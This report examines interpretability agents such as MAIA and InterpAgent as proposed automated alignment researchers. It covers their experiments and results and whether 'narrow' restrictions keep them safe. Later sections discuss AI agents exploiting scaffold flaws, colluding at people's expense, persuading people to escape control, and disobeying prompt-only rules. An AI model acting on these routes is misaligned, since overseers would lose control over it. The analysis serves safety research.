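# Narrow interpretability agents as alignment researchers: what the restriction keeps out and how far their results can be checked

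## What interpretability agents are and why they are proposed as alignment researchers

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs experiments on another neural network, in repeated rounds, and reports its conclusions. It might label a single component of that network, test a hypothesis about how several components work together, or look for behaviour that the network's developers did not intend. Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. Alignment research is a wider field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It draws on interpretability because a network's outputs alone may not reveal that the network relies on a biased shortcut or is deceiving its users.

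Some alignment researchers want to hand a growing share of their work to AI, and interpretability agents look like a reasonable place to start, partly because the job is specialised. An AI that only examines other networks might be useful without being as capable, or as dangerous, as a general-purpose system.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Developers choose the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each part of the network computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the need for interpretability to the fact that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

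The neuron is the smallest part of a model that researchers usually study. For each input, a neuron computes one number, its activation, and researchers try to find which inputs make it large. *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a neuron in an image model whose highest activations came from pictures of people in formal attire, with close-ups of their chins and necks. The neuron could be responding to chins, facial expressions or something worn at the neck. When the investigators added a bow tie to an image of a face, the activation went up. This favours neckwear, so we refer to the neuron below as the bow-tie neuron.

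Few neurons are this tidy, and many are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it has large activations for two distinct concepts and altering those activations changes the model's behaviour on both. For example, a neuron might respond to both bow ties and aeroplane propellers. Researchers therefore often study features rather than single neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that appears to stand for one concept, and it may spread over many neurons. If a layer's activations form a list of numbers *h*, the simplest kind of feature is a direction *φ* in the space of all such lists, and *φ*ᵀ*h* measures how strongly the feature is present. Whether all concepts take this form is an open question.

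The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns *h* into a much longer list *z*, and its decoder *D* tries to rebuild *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

over a large body of data. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, whose weight *λ* the researcher sets, pushes most entries of *z* to zero, so that only a few are active for any one input. Each entry is then a candidate feature. With luck, one of them is active when a bow tie appears and silent otherwise. But an SAE supplies only numbers, and somebody still has to look at the inputs that activate each entry and give it a name. Barez and colleagues also warn that many of the features SAEs extract may play no causal role in the model.

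Almost all language models are transformers, in which each layer contains attention heads as well as a block of neurons. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. In the sentence "He untied his bow tie and put it in a drawer", a head might carry information about the tie forward to the word "it". The neurons then transform the information at each position. The state after a layer equals the state before it plus the outputs of the attention heads and the neurons. This makes it possible to remove or swap one contribution and leave the others in place.

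A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task. In an image classifier, a bow-tie circuit might run from units that respond to edges, through a unit for paired triangles, to the bow-tie neuron and on to the output for "groom". To test whether the neuron belongs to that circuit, a researcher can use activation patching. She runs the network on a picture of a man in a bow tie and records the neuron's activation. Then she runs it on the same picture with the tie painted out, but puts the recorded activation back. If the score for "groom" recovers, the neuron carries information from the tie to the output. If the score stays low, the neuron may not belong to the circuit, though some other component may also need restoring alongside it. Barez and colleagues illustrate the same procedure with a security flaw in which a language model outputs a password after a secret trigger.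 Investigators scramble the input, then restore the original activations one block at a time until the password comes back, which shows where the model stores the faulty association.

Steering also intervenes on activations, to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. A researcher could average a language model's activations on sentences about bow ties, subtract the average on similar sentences about other clothes, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. If the text drifts towards formal dress, the vector has some influence on behaviour. Steering vectors often lose their effect, even on tasks close to the one they came from.

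The rest of this report relies on the distinction between observing a model and intervening on it. A set of pictures that activate a neuron shows a correlation, but an agent can test for a cause by editing a picture, patching an activation or steering the model's output.

### From labels to experiments

People did this work by hand at first, but there was soon too much of it. The earliest automated tools could only pick labels from a fixed vocabulary. In 2022, researchers at MIT CSAIL published MILAN, a procedure that describes neurons in image models in open-ended language. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied the idea to text, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of the much older GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. It runs GPT-2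 on 50,000 text excerpts, takes the 20 that activate a neuron most, and asks GPT-4 to briefly describe what they have in common. Others soon used the same approach on SAE features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these included features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

This is one-shot labelling, in which the model describes a component in a single pass from data that somebody else selected. A model given only pictures of people in formal attire may well label the bow-tie neuron "formal wear", and it cannot test the neuron on a picture of a cat in a bow tie. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) distinguishes labelling, where people decide which experiments to run and the model automates the analysis, from the work of agents, which also design the experiments.

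The first such agent appeared in September 2023 in *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023), which gave a language model a series of unknown functions that it could study only by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. One function returned the capital of any country, except for countries in South America, where it returned "undefined". An agent that tries Japan and Mexico will conclude that the function returns capitals, and will miss the exception unless it also tries a South American country such as Peru. The functions imitated parts of neural networks, but the researchers had built them and so knew the correct answers.

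Work on real components followed in April 2024, when *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) presented MAIA. This agent investigates individual neurons inside trained image models, using tools to find, generate and edit pictures. MAIA ran the bow-tie experiment.

Like every interpretability agent, MAIA has three parts. The target model is the network being studied, here an image model. The backbone is the pretrained model that does the reasoning, here GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The scaffold is everything around the backbone that turns it into an agent: the prompt that states the question, the list of available tools, and the program that executes the backbone's requests and returns the results. Shaham and colleagues can use the same setup for a new question by rewriting the prompt, as they did to look for biases in an image classifier.

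Later agents have moved from images to language models and from single neurons to larger structures. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent directs several others, including one that extracts SAE features and another that explains them. Barez and colleagues point out that almost any interpretability method can become a tool for an agent to call. In their example, a model conceals a gender bias. An agent could check whether the model's activations carry information about gender, build a steering vector from what it finds, and test whether the model uses that direction when it answers.

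A specialised scaffold may not be necessary. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) observed that general coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code would already look for a circuit in a given model if told to.

### Why hand alignment research to AI

The argument for automating alignment research starts from a shortage of people. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, roughly 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1. By 2025 the number had grown sixfold, but it was still a small fraction of AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report that their models help to develop the next ones. If AI accelerates capabilities research while people alone do safety research, safety research will fall behind. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*,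 adds that building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that humans are slow and scarce. He aims for an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he argues could achieve whatever human labour would have achieved, only much faster.

In 2023 OpenAI set itself the goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It reasoned that its existing methods depended on people supervising the AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. An AI at about human level could help find new methods while people could still judge its work.

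An early proposal, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), proposed that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains. It predicted that these would be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems far beyond human ability, and said they would not need unrestricted internet access. It also assumed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, so human researchers could gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it.

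In the same document, OpenAI listed the objection that the least capable models that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous if they are not properly aligned. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the document, had raised a related problem in March 2022, in a post that *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He argued that most of the hours in empirical alignment research go into the same activities as other machine-learning research. An AI that is good at alignment research is therefore likely to be good at other machine-learning research too, and could speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment.

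### Why start with interpretability

Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments run entirely on a computer, with only a model and some processing power, and software for the common ones already exists. Most importantly, many claims can be tested causally. To test whether a neuron responds to bow ties, for example, an agent can add one to a picture and check whether the neuron activates, or switch the neuron off and see what the model gets wrong.

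*Prospects for alignment automation* extends the argument from testing single claims to scoring whole methods. It proposes that one agent develop a new interpretability method and give it to a second agent, which uses it on tasks the first has never seen. The reward depends on how much the method improves the second agent's performance or reduces the computation it needs. Suitable tasks take a lot of computation to solve by watching the model's behaviour but are easy to mark, such as predicting which training examples in a set would improve the model most. With a reward of this kind, developers could train an AI to do interpretability research much as they train one to write code that passes tests.

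Much of the work on other alignment problems, such as corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction) and power-seeking, consists of making vague concepts precise, and nobody can specify in advance a metric for how well that has been done. The post acknowledges that this kind of automation may therefore help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. An interpretability method that worked well on short tasks might be of little use for detecting a model that schemes towards a distant goal.

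Other parts of alignment research besides interpretability also have something to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI researchers devise training methods against ten failures, chosen from problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and flattery of the user. But that work consists of training models, so it again raises Leike's worry about a system that is just as useful for making AI more capable. An interpretability agent does not train models, which is a large part of why it seems the safer choice.

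The proposal's value depends on whether confining an AI to interpretability keeps out dangerous general capability, and whether people can check the results. An agent that labels neurons all day would look the same whether it lacked a dangerous ability or had no occasion to use it. A wrong label could also read well and fit most of the pictures, as "bow ties" would for a neuron that responds to any knotted fabric below a chin. Tan said in 2025 that reviewing the agents' work and deciding when to trust it had replaced running the experiments as the bottleneck.

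## How an agent runs an experiment, step by step

An agent's label is only as trustworthy as the experiments behind it. To show what those experiments involve, this section follows MAIA, the historical prototype that tested the bow-tie neuron, from its query to its final label. MAIA's backbone is far weaker than current models, but later systems, such as *LINE* (2026) for neurons in vision models, still work in repeated rounds.

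### One investigation by MAIA

The backbone starts with two pieces of text. The first lists every function the backbone may call, with short examples. The second is the query, which for this task asks which visual concepts most activate a given neuron. In the query, Shaham and colleagues also instruct the backbone to write a list of hypotheses and a short Python program to test them, then wait. The scaffold runs the program, which raises its own safety questions, and returns the resulting numbers and pictures. The backbone then revises its list and writes another program, and is supposed to continue until it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis.

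The functions come in two classes. The System class connects the agent to the target model. The agent specifies a model, a layer and a unit number, and can then submit any images to that neuron. For each image, it receives the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image with everything darkened except the region that produced that activation. The Tools class supplies images to submit and helps the agent interpret the results.

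MAIA often starts by calling a function that searches ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for the 15 images that activate the neuron most. For the bow-tie neuron, these are the photographs of people in formal dress, which fit several hypotheses: "bow ties", "anything worn at the neck", "chins" and "formal clothes".

So the agent makes pictures to distinguish between these hypotheses, using a second function that sends written prompts to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one published experiment, MAIA used it to generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties. If the activation stays high for a dog in a bow tie, human chins are probably not the cause.

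A third function generates a picture and then changes one thing in it, for example by replacing the bow tie with a plain shirt. Ideally the face, pose and background stay the same, so if the activation drops, the missing tie is the likely reason. Under the function's instructions, the agent must ask for replacements, never removals, because the editing model handles removals badly.

By this point the agent has a favourite hypothesis, such as bow ties, and may read it into new pictures. To guard against this, MAIA has a description function that sends the pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V with no information about the earlier experiments. The fresh copy describes the bright regions, and a related function summarises what a group of pictures has in common. If the description is "a knot of fabric" where MAIA expected a bow tie, MAIA has a reason to reconsider. However, only the description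 of the results is blind. MAIA still chooses which pictures to test and whether to request a blind description at all. Shaham and colleagues observed that it tended to request one when earlier hypotheses had failed or the pictures were complicated, so an agent that is confident in a wrong hypothesis may never do so.

At the end of each round, the agent chooses which results to record in a log. Anything it leaves out is unavailable in later rounds. The log can also include a prompt to keep experimenting if the agent's own pictures have not reached an activation threshold based on the photographs. This helps keep the agent from settling on a concept that activates the neuron only weakly.

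When the agent is confident, it writes a short label and a longer description. Under the query's instructions, both should be selective ("dogs running on the grass" rather than "dog") and complete, with unrelated concepts joined by "OR". For our neuron, the label might be "bow ties", or "bow ties OR aeroplane propellers" if the agent had also tested propellers.

The query tells the agent to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than those in previous experiments. That makes sense if the aim is to find whatever activates the neuron most, but it conflicts with the process above because a low activation is often more informative. If the neuron barely responds to an ordinary necktie, the hypothesis "anything worn at the neck" is wrong, but an agent that followed the instruction literally would keep it.

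### How good MAIA's labels were

Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, a transformer trained without labels; and the image half of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. They compared MAIA with MILAN, the one-shot procedure from 2022, and with eight human interpretability researchers. The human researchers received the same query and tools as MAIA and labelled a quarter of the units.

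Nobody knows the correct label for a neuron in a trained model, so the test measures how well each label predicts the neuron's activations on new pictures. For every label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, which made a pool of 42 prompts for a neuron with labels from all three sources. A separate copy of GPT-4 then read one label at a time and picked the seven prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it worst. The image generator DALL-E 3 drew the pictures, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on them. If a label is good, the prompts that fit it best should produce pictures with high activations. Pooling the prompts also penalises incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a prompt about a dog as one of the worst fits, even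 though the neuron will activate on the picture.

These are the average activations on the pictures that each label picked out as a good fit:

| Target model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA did better than MILAN on all three models and came close to the experts on two. Most of its advantage on ResNet-152 came from the last group of layers, where its labels scored 7.10 against MILAN's 5.41. In the group before that, MAIA and MILAN both scored 1.28, while the experts scored 2.59. In the earliest group, MAIA's labels predicted almost nothing, since the pictures that fitted them averaged 0.78 and the unrelated ones averaged 0.69. The test can only compare labels that somebody proposed, so if MILAN, MAIA and the expert all missed the propellers, there would probably be no propellers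 in the pool.

To compare labels with a known answer, the researchers built 85 synthetic neurons from software that finds a named object in a picture. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog on a leash. Human judges saw the true label beside two descriptions and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%, which is close to a tie. They preferred the experts' description to MILAN's more often, in 83% of trials, but the comparisons with experts covered only a quarter of the neurons. The synthetic neurons represented only things that object-finding software can recognise. Real neurons can also detect features that the set didn't include, such as edges or the spoke-like pattern that flower petals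 share with bicycle wheels.

The researchers also took tools away to see which ones mattered. Using only photographs or only generated pictures made the labels worse on average than using both. On CLIP, the version with only photographs scored 2.34 and the one with only generated pictures scored 3.62. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the score to 4.34. The switch helped by a similar amount on ResNet-152 but did not help on DINO. Shaham and colleagues infer that MAIA may be limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. That is plausible, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures, so MAIA may have gained partly from experimenting on pictures in the same style as the test.

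### Choosing neurons for a dog classifier

The most convincing result for MAIA may be one in which its judgements fed into a classifier, because a classifier's accuracy is easy to measure, while a wrong label can go unnoticed. The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, to recognise four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background. The test pictures changed the pairings, so a network that had learned to recognise snow or jungle instead of the dog would do badly.

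MAIA had to find neurons that responded to one breed wherever the dog was standing. The researchers first shortlisted 50 neurons using an ℓ1 penalty, the same kind of term that keeps most entries of an SAE at zero. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50, typically by generating all four breeds in several settings, and kept 22. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons, using the original, unbalanced pictures.

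| Neurons used | Number | Balanced pictures available | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in the original model | 512 | No | 0.731 |
| The statistical shortlist | 50 | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the shortlist | 22 | No | 0.705 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | No | 0.757 |
| MAIA's choice | 22 | No | 0.837 |
| Statistical choice | 147 | Yes | 0.830 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | Yes | 0.865 |

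The comparison with other sets of 22 neurons rules out the explanation that a smaller classifier does better just because it is smaller. MAIA's choice also roughly matched that of a method with access to balanced pictures, which people often lack. MAIA must therefore have learned something true about many of these neurons, whether or not its written descriptions of them were accurate.

The researchers did give MAIA a good deal of help. In the query, they listed the five settings in the data, defined a spurious neuron as one that depended on things other than the dog, and told MAIA to choose "spurious" when in doubt, though they didn't reveal which background went with which breed. MAIA was therefore checking for a problem that people already suspected. The result also comes from one selection of neurons on one dataset. Shaham and colleagues reported that MAIA found only broad categories of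 failure when it looked for biases in an ImageNet classifier with less specific guidance.

### Where MAIA went wrong

Errors in MAIA's image tools sometimes led it to the wrong label. Stable Diffusion sometimes gave an attribute to the wrong object, and the editing model did poorly on unusual requests, such as replacing a person with a vase. If MAIA requests a cat wearing a bow tie and gets a cat beside a man wearing one, it may mistake a high activation for a response to a cat in a bow tie.

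MAIA also showed confirmation bias, which better image tools would not have fixed. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any of the photographs had, then wrote an overly specific description based on that picture without testing anything else. Shaham and colleagues warn more generally that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples and needs a person to catch such mistakes. They add that if MAIA finds no problem in a model, this is not evidence that there is none.

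### A similar loop for language models

MAIA needs somebody to tell it which neuron to study. This is a serious limitation for language models, where an SAE can produce thousands of features for a single layer and most of them may be irrelevant to the user's question. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, 2026) addresses this with InterpAgent, a system that has one loop for finding features and another for explaining them. Its supervising agent has instructions never to invent its own tasks. The target models are mainly from Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. In the main comparison, the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

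The explanation loop starts with a candidate label, which can be an ordinary one-shot label. The agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar passages that should not. It runs them through the target model and records the activations. The label is scored on seven measures, and the agent uses the weakest scores to decide what to change. For example, if a label fits too many passages that leave the feature inactive, it is probably too broad. The loop ends after a fixed number of revisions, or earlier if the leading label stops changing and new control passages produce no further counterexamples. If two labels with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

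Two of the seven measures compare activations directly. One is a significance test, and the other is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average activations of the two groups divided by their pooled standard deviation:

*d* = (*ā*⁺ − *ā*⁻) / *s*

Here *ā*⁺ is the average for passages that should activate the feature, *ā*⁻ the average for those that should not, and *s* the pooled standard deviation. The other five measures rely on a language model or on software that compares the meanings of texts. In one, a language model reads the label and tries to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled set. In another, it rates how well the label fits the strongest examples. The system ranks the competing labels on each measure and averages the ranks.

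In one case, the one-shot label for a feature was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting. The passages that activated the feature were about technical problems, but they were also in informal French, which the label missed. All four revisions mentioned French, and within a few rounds the best reached a *d* of 2.53, compared with zero for the original. The case also shows a weakness in the ranking. The third revision ranked above the original label because it did better on measures that depend on how the text reads. But its *d* was −0.72, which means that the passages it predicted would activate the feature did so less than the controls.

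Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of the revised labels ranked first for 63.5% of the 1,600 features tested with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% of the 300 tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% of the 60 tested with Claude 4 Sonnet. They present this as a consistent gain over one-shot labelling.

The figures are less impressive than they look because each one-shot label competed against four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance. Gemini and Claude are almost exactly at that level, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The chance level may be somewhat lower than 80%, because revisions of the same label resemble one another. If all four were identical, they would count as one competitor and win half the time. So revision may improve the labels, but these percentages do not show by how much. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the agent's final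 label would be much more informative.

The revisions are cheap. In a test on 26 features with GPT-4o mini, the loop made 13 model calls per feature instead of one and cost 34 times as much, but still less than one cent.

### Finding the feature in the first place

The discovery loop needs groups of prompts, such as 500 in each of several languages. It records how strongly every feature responds to every prompt and groups prompts with similar activation patterns. It then tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. With thousands of features, some will pass by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests and discards small differences. A language model then screens the remaining candidates. It kept 18 of 2,453 for Romance languages and six of 3,394 for Semitic languages.

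The best check on this loop comes from a transformer whose neurons people had already studied by hand. An earlier team had trained it on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret, and had identified four neurons that help it close quotation marks. The discovery loop found two of the four without knowing about them. According to Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, this took under two minutes, compared with about a day for the manual analysis. The loop can only find distinctions that somebody has built into the prompts, which here were sorted by type of quotation mark. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it could not stand out.

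The system can also steer the target model to test whether a feature affects its behaviour. When the researchers amplified a feature labelled as Spanish, Gemma's completion of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael and the University of Iowa to Carlos and the University of Costa Rica. But steering is optional and by default doesn't affect how the labels are ranked, so a label can rank first without any evidence that the feature influences what the model writes.

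### What the loop demands of the backbone

Forming hypotheses takes knowledge of the world. An agent must recognise informal French to propose the label "informal French", and must know something about clothes to distinguish bow ties from other neckwear. It also has to use a failed test to improve its guess, which weaker models seem to do poorly. With GPT-4o mini, the first revision was the best of the five labels for only 6% of features in one layer and 9% in another, well below the 20% expected by chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was the best for about a quarter of features.

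Designing a control is hard because the agent has to think of a rival to its own explanation and then construct an input for which the two predict different activations. For the bow-tie neuron, "a man in a necktie" is a good control, but "a red bus" is a poor one because nearly every hypothesis predicts a low activation for it. The task becomes harder as concepts become less concrete. When InterpAgent tested its labels for neurons in the Python model, it predicted activations perfectly for error-handling commands, which have an obvious form, but with only 69% accuracy for class definitions.

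A more basic requirement is that the backbone model can write working code, and this ruled out some models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a comparison of methods for describing neurons, ran MAIA with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4V. Even with GPT-4o, MAIA produced no description on its first attempt for about 10 neurons in one target model and 20 in another. Three smaller open models did not work well as backbones. They failed to write programs that would run, accepted only one picture at a time, and lost track of the pictures when the prompt was long. Later that year, other researchers built a version called OpenMAIA on open-source models.

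The agent must also judge its evidence and decide whether it has enough. InterpAgent moves part of this work from the backbone to the scaffold, which fixes the measures and the stopping rules. MAIA leaves nearly all of it to the backbone, which is how the backbone could settle on a label because of one underwater picture. Human experts using MAIA's tools needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, but used as many as 39 for difficult ones. An agent that stops after four or five revisions cannot keep working on a difficult neuron as the experts did, however good its judgement is.

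## What "narrow" can mean: the task, the interface or the ability

Calling MAIA narrow could mean that it has one job, that its interface allows few actions, or that it lacks the ability to do anything else. MAIA's only job is to investigate neurons, but its backbone, GPT-4V, has to know about clothes, write Python and weigh evidence to work out what the bow-tie neuron responds to, and it can do much else. The three meanings are very different claims about safety, and it is easy to establish one and then mistakenly rely on another.

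### Three restrictions

A task restriction limits what people ask the agent to do. Examples are MAIA's query for the concepts that activate one neuron and an instruction to do only interpretability. This kind of restriction depends entirely on the backbone model to understand the instruction and follow it.

An interface restriction limits which actions the agent's environment will carry out. If the scaffold can only run four functions on a target model, a request to send an email fails however the agent words it. The program code and the computer running it enforce the limit, so it holds even if the backbone doesn't follow instructions.

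A capability restriction limits what the backbone knows or can do, whatever anyone asks of it. A model that has never learned to program cannot write a computer virus, even if a user asks for one and the scaffold would run it.

One way to tell the three restrictions apart is by what removes them. Deleting the instruction removes a task restriction, and connecting the agent to an ordinary computer removes an interface restriction. A capability restriction remains after both changes, and removing it requires training the model further or giving it something to learn from.

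"Narrow" is harder to define when an agent can learn. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objects that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI conflates a system's ability to learn tasks with its ability to perform them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, also treats the two as separable. An agent that cannot break into a computer today might manage it after reading a manual, if the scaffold lets it fetch one. A capability restriction therefore has to cover what the backbone could learn from the material it can reach, which depends partly on the interface. Carlsmith expects unwanted improvements to be easier to prevent when a model's weights stay fixed, and harder to predict in systems that remember earlier events. Interpretability agents can have both features. MAIA's weights stay fixed, but its log carries results from one round to the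 next.

Carlsmith similarly writes that developers can try to keep a capable AI from seeking power by controlling its objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances, which include the options open to it. Capability and interface restrictions correspond closely to control over capabilities and circumstances. A task restriction is weaker than control over objectives, because it is only an instruction, and a model can understand what its developers want without pursuing it.

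*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make an agent narrow. Developers can limit its intelligence by training it on a small dataset for one task or by distilling it from a general model (training a smaller model on the general model's outputs). They can also limit its actions to its own domain, such as driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. Both methods differ from telling a general model to stick to one subject.

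### Four systems

A system can have any one of these restrictions without the other two:

| System | Task restriction | Interface restriction | Capability restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model told to do only interpretability, with an open computer | Yes | No | No |
| The same model behind a fixed menu of experiments, with no instruction | No | Yes | No |
| Small model trained only to describe activations, with an open computer | No | No | Yes |
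| Team of specialised agents | On each member | Depends on what the members share | On each member, but perhaps not on the team |

If a frontier model (one of the most capable available) is instructed to do only interpretability, it can still do everything it could do before.

InterpAgent, the system from the previous section that finds and explains features, has an instruction of this kind. The prompt for its supervising agent, printed in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, includes the line "NEVER create or invent new tasks on your own". The paper describes no mechanism that enforces this. The supervisor's only tools are its two subagents, which is a kind of interface restriction, but both subagents can run Python.

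The subagents also have written rules. The one that explains features must execute only explicitly requested tasks and must never modify code unless instructed. Its tools return code as text, which it passes to a Python interpreter, and the paper mentions no check that it passes the code on unchanged. If the tools ran the code themselves and the agent had no interpreter, the rule against modifying code would become an interface restriction. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando probably wrote these rules to keep the pipeline orderly rather than to contain a dangerous agent, and they report no case of an agent breaking them. But the prompt would be the only safeguard if an agent did decide to invent a task.

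The same frontier model could instead be given a fixed interface that only lets it find pictures, edit a picture, measure an activation and submit a label. It would know as much as before, but it could take only those four actions, even if you deleted the instruction or told it to do whatever it liked.

The menu also has to let an interpretability agent report to people, and it does not stop false labels from getting into those reports. Carlsmith points out that a system that can only answer questions may still count as an agent, and Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the abilities that could help an AI escape human control.

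For the small model, "trained only to describe activations" can mean two things. If developers train it from scratch on nothing but activation records and their descriptions, the training limits what it is able to do. Even if it were connected to the internet and told to cause trouble, it would probably just describe an activation. But developers can also start with a general language model and specialise it afterwards, as Carlsmith notes of GPT-3. That changes what the model usually does but may leave much of its earlier ability in place.

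Even the version trained from scratch needs some knowledge of the world to produce a label such as "informal French". It also only produces labels, and turning it into an agent would mean training it to form hypotheses and design experiments, which would loosen the restriction.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a more deliberate way to build such a model, in which a safe general AI with no goals of its own writes training data for a single domain. The domain would be chosen so that the narrow model gained no expertise in areas such as persuasion and hacking. They think this could give strong assurance that the narrow model could not escape human control by itself, even if it were superhuman at its job. For interpretability, the training data would have to teach a model to program experiments on neural networks without teaching it much that is useful for hacking. This may be possible for simple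 experiments, but the two skills overlap.

Finally, Carlsmith warns that a suitably coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a quite general agent. Suppose one agent plans, another writes code, a third studies neurons and a fourth corresponds with human researchers, and each lacks the others' skills. The planner doesn't need to know how to program if it can ask the programmer, so restricting each member's capabilities does not restrict the team's in the same way. The team could also do something nobody had requested while each member stayed within its job. InterpAgent is a very small team of this kind. Its agents share one Python environment, in which variables persist between calls, so the division of labour does not isolate them from one another.

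The members of such a team cooperate because people built them to. Bengio and colleagues worry that AIs could also collude, cooperating at people's expense. They argue that if collusion made it easier for two AIs to achieve their goals, it would be rational, and nobody would need to program it. They extend the argument to narrow agents with complementary skills, and think collusion is especially likely among copies of one system because the copies share the same goals. A team whose members all run on one backbone resembles that case.

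Drexler is more optimistic and argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. However, he is writing about oracles, systems that answer questions, while Bengio and colleagues are writing about agents that try to preserve themselves, so both could be right. Interpretability agents plan and act over many rounds, which makes them less like oracles but does not by itself give them a goal of self-preservation.

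### The argument from narrowness

The argument that interpretability agents are safe because they are narrow goes roughly like this:

1. The agent receives only interpretability tasks.
2. What people give the agent sets the limits of what it can do.
3. Interpretability needs no dangerous ability.
4. So the agent has no dangerous ability.

Even if the third premise is true, it is only about the job. Let *N* be the set of abilities that interpretability needs, *A* the set that the backbone has, and *D* the set of dangerous ones. The premise is that *N* ∩ *D* = ∅, while the conclusion is that *A* ∩ *D* = ∅. The conclusion would follow if *A* contained nothing beyond *N*, but assigning the agent to interpretability doesn't remove the backbone's other abilities.

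The second premise seems to close this gap because "give" is ambiguous. If it refers to tasks, the premise is about what the agent does, and holds only as long as the agent complies. If it refers to tools, the premise is about the effects the agent can have. The premise is about ability only if "give" refers to training, and the argument then needs a different first premise, about what the backbone learned rather than what jobs it receives. A year of logs containing only neuron experiments is decent evidence that the agent did not use a dangerous ability on those jobs. Treating the logs as evidence that the agent lacks the ability switches from the first meaning of "give" to the third.

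A user may give an agent one interpretability task, but the agent sets itself many smaller ones. When asked what a neuron responds to, it may decide to write a program, generate pictures or look for missing software. It also reads text from the target model, some of which it might mistake for an instruction. InterpAgent, for example, logs its prompts, measurements and interventions, which helps people inspect what it did, but a log shows a forbidden step only after the agent has taken it. A scaffold that accepts only listed experiments would keep the smaller tasks within bounds too, but the limit would then come from the interface rather than the instruction.

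Limits on an agent's tools depend on its abilities more than they appear to. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that hires a contractor, Bob, without giving him access to its bank account. This is a sensible precaution, but if Bob were better at hacking, it might fail without the company noticing. Similarly, leaving out an email function prevents an agent from sending email only if the agent can't find a flaw in the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues add that a general model may have skills that nobody trained into it, because it can combine separate pieces of knowledge, and that a narrow AI might find a way to create more capable versions of itself.

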